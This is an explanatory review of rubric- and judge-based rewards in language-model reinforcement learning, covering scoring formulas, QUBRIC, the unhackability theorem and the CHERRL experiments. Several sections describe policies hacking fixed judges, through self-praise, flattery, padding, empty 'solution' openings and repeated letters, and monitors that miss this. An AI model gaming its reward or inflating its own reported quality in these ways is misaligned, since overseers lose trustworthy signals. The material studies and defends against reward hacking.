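Here wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, ignoring any minus sign. The mark mⱼ is 1 if the reply meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total points keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria the rubric has. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic verifier is the special case with a single criterion.

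The earlier rubric for the feverish child gives 5 points for the emergency signs, 3 for asking about fluids and 2 for avoiding jargon. Suppose it also includes a fault worth −4 for recommending aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in children. The denominator is then 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14.

| Reply | Formula above | Faults subtracted, divided by positive points |
|---|---|---|
| Names emergency signs only; no aspirin | 9/14 = 0.64 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
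| Asks about fluids, avoids jargon; no aspirin | 9/14 = 0.64 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Meets all three; recommends aspirin | 10/14 = 0.71 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Meets none; no aspirin | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0 |
| Meets none; recommends aspirin | 0 | 0 (−4/10, raised to 0) |

The last column follows Rao and Callison-Burch, who subtract the points for a fault and divide by the positive points only. In RL the choice between the two formulas rarely matters. For any one question, one score is the other stretched and shifted, and standardizing the rewards within each group during training removes that difference. The choice matters only at the lowest score, where the second formula gives the same score to a useless reply and to one that is both useless and dangerous.

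When a rubric score is a sum, points earned for merits can offset points lost for faults. The reply that recommends aspirin but does everything else well therefore scores higher than the one that only names the emergency signs. A physician who disagreed with that ranking would have to deduct more than 5 points for recommending aspirin.

### When unlike replies earn the same total

The first two replies in the table both earn 9/14, so they receive the same reward in training, but they differ in ways that matter to a parent. One warns of the emergency signs in language the parent may not follow. The other is clear and asks a useful question but never mentions an emergency.

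Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to the sum for this reason and another. Points show how much a criterion should count, but not how useful its mark is for telling better replies from worse ones. If all the sampled replies avoid aspirin, the 4 points cannot help to rank them. In the paper's data, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same mark on every reply in a group.

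Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from educational testing. An examiner who sees which questions a student got right can estimate the student's ability better by taking into account how hard each question was and how well it separates strong students from weak ones. Yazdani and colleagues treat a reply as the student and the criteria as the questions. A reply has a hidden quality z, and its chance of meeting criterion j is

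P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the area under a normal distribution to the left of a point. The *difficulty* bⱼ is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The *discrimination* aⱼ sets how sharply the chance rises as quality improves.

A small network reads the question and the criterion and predicts a and b. For each possible z, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the marks the reply received by a bell-shaped term that makes extreme values of z unlikely. The z with the highest product becomes the reward. After each training step, the method updates the network to fit the latest marks, because a criterion gets easier as the policy improves.

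Some invented values show how this breaks the tie:

| Criterion | Points | Difficulty b | Discrimination a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names emergency signs | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Asks about fluids | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids jargon | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 4 | −1 | 1 |

If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the most probable quality is 0.70 for the reply that names the emergency signs and 0.47 for the clear reply. Few replies name the signs, and those that do are usually good, so this mark outweighs two easier ones. If naming the signs instead had a difficulty of 0 and all four discriminations were 1, the order would reverse, with 0.34 for the clear reply and −0.16 for the one that names the signs.

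This calculation ignores the physician's points, which could be a serious drawback in medicine. If otherwise thorough replies recommend aspirin as often as careless ones do, the fault is a weak sign of general quality, so the network will tend to give it a low discrimination and replies will lose little credit for it. The method assumes that every criterion measures one shared quality. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics of that sort, and suggest that rubrics with real trade-offs may need several qualities.

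They tested the method on four sets of questions in medicine, science and general tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. On average, a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 70.0% of the available points before RL, 73.8% after RL with the weighted sum and 75.5% after RL with the new reward. The gains over the sum were largest on criteria the model had often missed. In medicine and science, they were 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight difficulty bands. With two other policies, the share of criteria met was about the same for both rewards, with the new reward 0.2 points worse on one policy and 0.1 better on the other. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point advantage with Qwen3.5-4B is suggestive at best.

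Breaking ties probably explains little of it. Only 5.8% of pairs of medical replies were tied under the sum, and the new reward reduced this to 3.6%. In science the share fell from 20.6% to 19.1%.

The method's clearer benefit is that it needs fewer calls to the judge. Grading eight replies on ten criteria takes 80 calls per question. Because the model estimates how informative each mark would be, it can use only the most informative criteria. With half of the criteria, it was within 0.1 points of the weighted sum that used all of them, and in medicine and science it cut the number of calls by 49%.

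Yazdani and colleagues also corrupted some of the judge's marks on purpose. When the errors fell on 30% of the criteria, the new reward stayed closer to the correct training signal than a plain count of criteria met did. When the judge was too lenient with longer replies, the new reward did slightly worse than the count.

### What training against rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics as the reward for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, with 16 replies to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

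Their main comparison was with a judge that read the question and the reply and gave one rating from 1 to 10. They also tried a judge that saw a reference answer, and a judge that used the same four general criteria for every question. For rubrics specific to each question, they tried both the weighted sum and having the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating.

The version with one overall rating did best, beating the judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%. Gunjal and colleagues reported the same figures in the paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The weighted sum also improved on the starting model, but they found fixed weights brittle. The list of general criteria did poorly because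 it missed what mattered in each question.

The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the one on HealthBench but more reliable, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key and a program read most of the policy's choices. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the HealthBench evaluation, a weakness similar to one in Su and colleagues' tests, although the evaluation used different questions, with rubrics written by physicians.

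Another experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policy was trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The reply only | 23.9% |
| The reply and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that o3-mini wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
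| A rubric that o3-mini wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric without a reference answer worked about as well as a reference answer alone. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric beat the reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they say it clearly won. What seems to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another of theirs, so a gap of about a point means little.

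Results with small rubric writers support the advocates' case better. In a near-identical set-up, the policy scored 31.9% with rubrics written without reference answers by a 7-billion-parameter model, no larger than the policy itself. That is eight points more than it scored when the judge had no rubric. Such a small model can't have supplied much expertise that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, lacked, so splitting the question into criteria seems to have helped in itself. Rubrics also raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but the difference was only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

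Rao and Callison-Burch's training run was much smaller. They used 402 prompts that test whether a model follows complicated instructions, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt, and kept 81 for validation. The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, and judging cost about $12 over 50 training steps. The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect replies rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The average reply shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens.

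They chose the best of ten checkpoints on those same 81 prompts, which favors a checkpoint that scored well by luck, and the training score declined in the last two of five passes through the data. When they drew new replies and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. On IFEval, a test of simple instructions that a program can check, most categories improved or held steady, but the gains were again not significant. Replies improved most on style and format criteria and still failed some criteria about content and facts.

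In Yazdani and colleagues' runs, the new reward also produced shorter replies than the weighted sum did with every policy, even though a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* reports almost no correlation between a reply's length and its HealthBench score, at most 0.08 in either direction for any method. These results don't cover qualities that no criterion mentions.

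Rubrics may also be useful where an automatic verifier exists, because they can penalize a false step on the way to a right answer. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work that got better results by combining verifiable rewards for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

### Vague questions yield vague rubrics

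The bicarbonate rubric works because the question has a fairly definite answer. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUBRIC* that the need for such questions is the main constraint on grading by rubric. Good replies to "explain machine learning" can cover so many things that no list could include them all. The rubric's author then falls back on criteria such as "the explanation is clear and accurate", which leave the judge grading the reply as a whole again.

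Rubric criteria differ in how much of the knowledge needed for grading they contain. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" contains all of it, so the judge only has to find the statement. "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands" leaves it to the judge, which must know the science. Most criteria fall somewhere in between.

A language model can make the question more specific, but it tends to do so by citing a guideline or glossary that doesn't exist. The rubric then mostly tests whether the policy refuses to answer. If every reply fails, the policy learns nothing.

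QUBRIC, developed mainly at Amazon, rewrites the question and the rubric together. Four strong models answer the original question, and the system extracts the main points from their answers and builds a realistic scenario in which a policy must work out one or two of them. Automated checks discard scenarios that give away the answer or contradict themselves. To write the rubric, the system compares a strong model's reply with the policy's own and turns what the policy missed into criteria, worth 3 points if critical and 1 if optional. It keeps only questions on which the untrained policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%, so that replies differ enough to learn from. The rubrics stay fixed during training, whereas other researchers revise them or drop criteria at random.

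The reward is 0.7 times the score on the question's own rubric plus 0.3 times the score on a general rubric for safety, accuracy and format. The general rubric proved useful in an Amazon shopping assistant. Using specific rubrics instead of general ones raised the assistant's helpfulness score from 58.65 to 67.64, but it began to repeat recommendations and invent product codes. Adding the general rubric largely stopped this.

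Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 rewritten questions. They compared it with the same model before RL and with a version trained by rubric on the original questions.

| Test | Before RL | Rubrics, original questions | Rubrics, rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat prompts (ArenaHard) | 71.0 | 68.6 | 76.5 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 51.6 | 51.2 | 58.9 |
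| Simple checkable instructions (IFEval) | 84.0 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| Moral, legal and narrative reasoning (average of three tests) | 56.4 | 58.1 | 62.7 |

With the original questions, rubric training made the model slightly worse on difficult prompts and on creative writing. The rewritten questions made it better on both, but slightly worse at following simple instructions. The reasoning tests covered subjects outside the training data. The score on one of them, a test of narrative puzzles, rose from 64.5 to 68.8, and a lenient judge can't explain that gain because the test has an answer key. Claude Sonnet 4, a different model from the training judge, graded the moral and legal tests. The reasoning results come from single runs.

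Users will still ask vague questions, and rubrics for those are as hard to write as before. QUBRIC depends on a policy applying what it learns from narrow scenarios to broad requests. The gain in creative writing suggests that some of this learning carries over. In the legal test, the gain was 12.6 points on open-ended writing tasks but only 3.2 on case analysis that relied on legal knowledge.

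## The case that training exploits any fixed judge

In Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded every reply throughout training. The judge stayed the same while the policy changed, so by the end it was grading kinds of replies that the original policy had rarely produced. Sceptics of learned judges begin their argument with this mismatch. A developer can measure a judge's accuracy on answers from an untrained policy, but that measurement may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training later produces.

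### How a small flaw grows

A judge's random mistakes only slow RL down, but a mistake that the policy can trigger becomes more common as training rewards it. A small calculation shows how common it can become.

Suppose the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones also accepts every wrong answer with a certain feature, which one answer in 1,000 has. The policy starts out right 10% of the time. In an idealized model of RL, training multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(λr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%, where r is the average reward for that kind of answer and λ grows as training continues.

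| λ | Right answers | Wrong answers with the feature | Judge's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 10 | 97% | 2.6% | 90% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Before training, the flaw raises the acceptance rate from 18.0% to 18.1%, which no ordinary test of the judge would catch. At λ = 10 the policy is excellent. Further training ruins it, because a wrong answer with the feature scores 1.0 and a right answer only 0.9 on average. If the judge accepted every right answer, both kinds of answer would grow at the same rate and the policy would end up right 99% of the time. So a flaw takes over only if the judge scores answers that exploit it above the best honest work the policy can do. The policy must also produce the feature occasionally before training, because training multiplies the probability of an answer and cannot raise it from zero.

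Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind hypothesize that strong optimization against "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent" will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. They base this, in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, on mathematics experiments in which every policy trained alone against a judge learned to hack it. (RLAIF is RL from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) The research paper of the same title (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge's score kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell. The hypothesis covers only strong optimization and fixed judges, so it leaves open whether stopping early or updating the judge could prevent hacking.

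Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model has billions of parameters, and that a policy trained against one is almost certain to find *adversarial examples*, inputs that the model badly misjudges. He thought 10 or 20 steps of such training might work, but not 100 or 1,000. In one training run he described, the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum, as if the policy had solved all of its mathematics problems. The solutions began sensibly but then repeated a few letters over and over, and the judge scored them at 100%.

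Developers can add such nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy replied that this produces a new model with its own adversarial examples. He conceded that they would probably become harder to find with each round, though he wasn't sure.

His anecdote has no published details, and his step counts look too pessimistic, given that DeepSeek-R1 trained against a reward model for 400 steps. Steps also vary in size between training set-ups, so no single number of safe steps could apply to all of them.

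### What the unhackability theorem proves

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect score is completely safe to optimize. They call a pair of scores *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If T is a policy's average training score and R its average reference score, this means that two policies π and π′ exist with

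T(π) < T(π′) and R(π) > R(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*. A training score that gives every policy the same value is also unhackable, but a policy can't learn from it, so it doesn't count as *non-trivial*.

Suppose a policy can give three replies to the parent of a feverish child, and the judge can't tell a muddled reply from a useless one.

| Reply | Reference score | Judge's score |
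|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but muddled | 0.6 | 0 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

The judge never scores a worse reply above a better one. The pair of scores would be unhackable if each policy always gave a single reply, but language models sample their replies. A policy that always gives the muddled reply has a reference score of 0.6 and a judge's score of 0. A policy that gives the clear reply 30% of the time and the useless one 70% of the time gets 0.3 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the judge's score and halves the reference score.

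Giving the muddled reply some credit doesn't fix the problem unless the amount is exactly right. Suppose the judge scores it b. A policy that gives the clear reply with probability p, and otherwise the useless one, scores p with both graders. If b is 0.5, a mixture with p = 0.55 scores higher than the muddled reply with the judge but lower with the reference, which gives the muddled reply 0.6. The same conflict arises for some p whenever b is below 0.6, and the reverse conflict arises whenever b is above it. If b is 0.6, the judge ranks all policies exactly as the reference does.

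Skalse and colleagues prove this for any environment with a finite number of states and actions. If the set of possible policies contains some policy together with every slight adjustment of its probabilities, two non-trivial scores are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order. Considering only policies that already score well, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

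An imperfect but unhackable score always exists for a finite list of policies. For an infinite set that isn't broad in this sense, one may or may not exist. A language model's reachable policies may well form such a set, because the model has far fewer weights than there are possible combinations of answer probabilities.

The theorem also counts conflicts of any size. With b = 0.59, the judge in the example would be hackable, but the worst conflict would lose less than 0.01 of the reference score. The theorem also doesn't predict which way training will go. In the example, training against the judge should end with the policy always giving the clear reply, because only that reply earns a 1. Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition arguably too strict. Under that definition, a judge can be hackable because of complex behavior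 that has a low training score and a high reference score, even if a policy would hardly ever stumble on it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies to a training score that correlates with the reference score on the answers of some starting policy. Such a score is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it has a lower reference score than the starting policy. The judge in the example is not hackable by this definition, because the policy it scores highest is also the best one. It would be hackable if it scored the useless reply 1.1 for flattering the parent.

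The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of safety for imperfect judges, but it doesn't show how much optimization against a particular judge is safe. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and checking the trained policy before relying on it. They also noted in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking with some care. Whether care remains enough depends on what errors real judges make and how easily a policy can find them.

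### Biases that work on every question

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from biases. A judge makes an *error* when it lacks the knowledge to assess an answer, for example if it accepts that the square root of 36 is 7. It has a *bias* if its verdict changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the confidence of the wording. Biases matter more in RL because the policy can exploit an error only on questions the judge can't assess, while a confident tone can raise the score on any question.

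| Bias | What sways the judge | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Extra words | Pad an answer without adding content |
| Position | Being shown first or last | Judge the same pair in both orders |
| Flattery | Agreement with the user | Put a false belief in the question and compare a reply that agrees with one that corrects it |
| Self-praise | An answer's claims about its own quality | Add a sentence announcing that the answer meets every requirement |
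| Self-preference | The judge's own style of writing | Compare its verdicts on its own and other models' answers with human verdicts |

Zhou and colleagues turned tests like these into a benchmark covering 12 biases, including length, position and flattery. For each bias, they sampled 500 pairs of answers in which people had already marked the better one, then introduced the irrelevant feature. A strong model removed any pair in which this changed which answer was better. The benchmark scores a judge only on pairs it judged correctly before the change, so errors due to lack of ability don't count as bias. The researchers tested 11 judges that write out verdicts and 7 reward models, and found substantial biases in both groups, although the judges differed widely in which features affected them.

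Some of these biases are useless to a policy in training. The policy can't control whether its answer comes first or second, and there is no order when the judge grades one answer at a time.

Self-preference is also less of a problem in RL than in evaluation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that language models recognize and favor their own text. In RL, if a judge adds the same bonus to all 16 answers in a group, subtracting the group's average score removes it. The bonus remains in an evaluation where the judge compares the trained policy with a competitor's model.

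Length, flattery and self-praise are different because the policy controls them completely. In a 2026 DeepMind experiment, a policy learned to criticize solutions in front of a judge. Kenton and colleagues report that without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem.

### Empty answers that earned full marks

Training can exploit even a judge that has the right answer in front of it, which should be the hardest kind to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when one of their RL runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many announced a solution but never gave one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each reply with a reference answer and still accepted these empty openings as correct.

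The researchers then used five sets of questions in mathematics and general subjects to test a range of judges on ten empty replies, so every acceptance was a mistake. The last two rows show judges that the researchers retrained to avoid this mistake.

| Judge | Average false acceptances | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
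| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Su and colleagues' small judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Retrained judge, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Retrained judge, 32 billion parameters | 0.8% | 5.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the empty replies, yet on ordinary answers its agreement with human graders was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports the sceptics' central point, since testing the judge on ordinary answers did not reveal the flaw that ruined the training run. Qwen2.5-72B graded Su and colleagues' final tests, but the flaw probably didn't inflate their results, because the small judge that supplied the rewards seldom accepted empty replies.

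To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues started from the 160,000 labeled answers that Su and colleagues had used. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restated the task. They labeled these fragments wrong, added them to the original data and trained two new judges. None of the ten test replies appeared in the new data, so the low rates in the table reflect some generalization. The repair didn't make the judges too strict. The smaller one agreed with human graders at 0.90, against 0.91 for Su and colleagues' judge, which used the same base model and the same data without the fragments.

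The repair worked well on replies similar to those it targeted. The retrained judges accepted no empty replies on the mathematics questions, and their remaining mistakes were nearly all on one set of general questions. But ten fixed replies are a much weaker test than a policy that tries thousands of variations and keeps those that score well. Zhao and colleagues found that phrases close in meaning to the known ones could also fool judges, and GPT-4o accepted one of them on 16.1% of grade-school problems. They also note that a judge might give undue credit to phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the work, but leave this for future research.

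Other defenses were less dependable. Having the judge reason in writing and vote over five readings reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the rate for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the reply and the reference answer, without the question, eliminated Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances on grade-school mathematics. On one set of general questions, it reduced them only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see the question in such subjects.

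### Planting a bias and watching the policy find it

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the true quality of each reply, and a judge's biases all act at once. It is therefore hard to tell when hacking began or which bias caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment called CHERRL, which solves this problem by planting one known bias. Two copies of the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each reply. One copy scores the reply from 0 to 1 against a rubric. The other looks for a single feature and returns 1 if it is there and 0 if not. The policy, a small model called Qwen3-4B, trains on

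reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature

A reply that has the feature and meets half the rubric therefore earns as much as a perfect reply without the feature. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see which one is increasing the reward.

The researchers planted four features, one at a time: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the reply itself, and a fixed layout. They trained with each feature on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of complicated instructions), for eight settings in total. Hacking appeared in six, where the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score stalled or fell. The two exceptions were the warm closing on VerInstruct and the fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

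To date the start of hacking, the researchers tracked the average gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring replies that had the feature. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both exceeded set thresholds. Because the choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Range over the 12 combinations | Odds ratio |
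|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The researchers use the last column to explain why the policy finds some biases sooner. It gives the odds ratio for each feature in good versus bad replies during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means that the feature was equally common in both. For self-praise the ratio was about 0.5, so the odds that a good reply praised itself were about half those for a bad reply. Training on the rubric score therefore discouraged self-praise at first, and the policy took longer to adopt it even though the bonus outweighed the loss in rubric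 score.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only six runs, and a further check weakens it. The researchers repeated two settings with the bonus set to 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held. But at both values, the fixed layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than particular words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), and hacking began about 190 steps later with the fixed layout. The two settings involve different tasks, so the comparison isn't clean, but something besides the odds ratio must affect the timing.

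One possible explanation is how hard the feature is to produce. When the researchers simply asked Qwen3-4B to include each feature, it succeeded in at least 95% of 300 attempts for three of them, but in only 66% for the fixed layout. The layout also spread more slowly than the other features once hacking began.

A smaller bonus delayed hacking but did not prevent it. On HealthBench, with a bonus for particular words, hacking began at step 70 when the bonus was 1.0, step 91 when it was 0.5 and step 133 when it was 0.3.

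Hacking also reduced the policies' ability. The HealthBench policies were tested on HealthBench, and the VerInstruct policies on IFBench, which tests instruction-following that can be verified.

| Training | HealthBench score | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| RL without a planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Particular words rewarded | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Warm closing rewarded | 43.2 | no hacking |
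| Fixed layout rewarded | no hacking | 27.3 |
| Self-praise rewarded | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Self-praise was the slowest bias to take hold and did the most damage, leaving both policies worse than before training. On Arena-Hard, a general chat test that a language model grades, hacking often didn't show in the scores. The VerInstruct policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after training without a planted bias. The researchers suspect the grader also gave higher scores to the habits that the planted bias rewarded. If so, a developer who checks for hacking with another language model could miss it.

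CHERRL shows that a policy can find a consistent flaw within a few hundred steps, and that the flaw can undo the benefit of training. It is weaker evidence that judges' natural flaws do the same, because the planted bonus was worth half of a perfect rubric score, which is probably much larger and more consistent than many real biases. Qwen3.5-27B presumably has biases of its own, yet training against it without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score by 4.6 points (second row of the table), though that policy's score on a writing test fell from 4.5 to 4.1. All of the policies were copies of one small model, and a more capable policy might find subtler flaws.

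The researchers also used CHERRL to test whether a language-model agent could detect hacking from training logs alone. The agent sees each step's prompts, replies, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate rubric score or the planted feature. It compares replies from early and late in training, guesses what has changed, and measures how common the suspected behavior is at steps in between. It then narrows the search until it can name the step where the hacking began.

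The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also detected hacking in every run, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that read a few replies at 16 fixed points missed the hacking in three of the six runs, because a warm closing phrase is suspicious only when nearly every reply has one. In an exploratory run with a different model, the agent compared only the first and last steps and dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116.

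All six test runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted biases also left visible traces in the wording or layout of the replies. A medical policy that learned to sound certain about doubtful facts might not leave traces that are as easy to count.

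## The case that checkable tasks come first and others follow by transfer

If training tends to find the flaws in any fixed judge, a developer may do better to train on tasks that programs can check. On this view, judges are a side issue because these tasks determine how fast AI progresses. Its supporters agree that AI will master checkable tasks first, but they disagree about whether it will then master the others.

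The AI researcher Jason Wei gave this view its best-known form in his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He concludes that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check.

### What makes a task easy to check

Wei starts from the same gap between solving and checking that advocates of judges rely on, and notes that it varies by task. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but would take years to test.

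He lists five properties that make a task suitable for training. The table applies them to a contest problem with an answer key and to advice for the parent of a feverish child.

| Property | Contest problem | Advice to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly: doctors may agree on the danger signs but not on the best reply |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, a doctor needs minutes |
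| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Only as many as there are doctors |
| The check follows quality closely | Nearly always | Loosely: a child may recover despite bad advice |
| Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Only by averaging over many problems | Roughly |

For the parent's question, a language-model judge improves the second, third and fifth rows, because it reads a reply in seconds, runs in many copies and gives graded scores. It doesn't improve the first row, and the sceptics' whole objection concerns the fourth. Verifier's law therefore implies that judges will be useful to the extent that their scores follow quality.

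Wei bases the law on the idea that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a clear signal. As evidence, he points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks, so it is weak evidence that AI is harder to train on such tasks.

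Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them with a program and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. AlphaEvolve doesn't have to do well on problems it wasn't trained on, as a system in ordinary machine learning would, because nobody had the answer and one good solution is the goal. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

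### Turning an open task into a checkable one

Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or thorough test cases, can make a task easier to check, though sometimes only a little. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many answers, but checking a less famous name would still take work.

Writing is the obvious place to try this, since it makes up about a quarter of ChatGPT use and about 40% of work-related messages, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, developed at Baidu, starts from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. It shows the policy a prompt with its two replies in random order and asks which is better. The policy reasons and then answers A or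 B, and a program checks the letter.

In the example of the feverish child, the policy might receive one reply that lists the emergency signs and another that only recommends rest. Its reward is 1 for choosing the first and 0 for choosing the second.

After the conversion, the policy is rewarded only for choosing between two finished replies, not for writing one. In early runs, its own replies became very short and stayed that way. Zhang, Ding and colleagues fixed this by adding back a reward model, which scored ordinary replies to a set of prompts about 5% as large as the main one, with a weight of 0.1. The method therefore still relies in small part on a reward model, which it was meant to replace.

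Like the labels that trained Liu and colleagues' judge, the answer key now records which reply people preferred, not a fact. Lucky guesses also earn the full reward.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that a 14-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat one trained with the reward model alone by 3.29 points, averaged over seven benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter policy gained 2.6 points. The average is hard to interpret because it combines scores out of 10 on one benchmark with scores out of 100 on others, and a language model grades most of the seven. Still, the result suggests that practice in judging helps a policy write, which is a form of transfer.

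### Slow progress or transfer

Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at checkable tasks than at the rest. Karpathy makes a similar argument in a November 2025 post, quoted on the blog of software developer Simon Willison (2025). He requires an environment in which a system can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Medical advice fails the first requirement, since nobody can rerun a child's illness with different advice. In a copy of the post on MarketNews, Karpathy adds that creative and strategic tasks lag behind, and that progress on them depends on imitation or on generalization, "fingers crossed".

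Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more confident about generalization. In February 2026 he told Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he already saw substantial generalization from checkable to uncheckable tasks.

Amodei argues from the history of language models. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as estimating the next price in a list of house sizes and prices. He thinks RL is going through the same change, starting with mathematics contests and moving on to code and many other tasks. He argues that developers don't need an environment for every skill, only enough variety for the policy to generalize.

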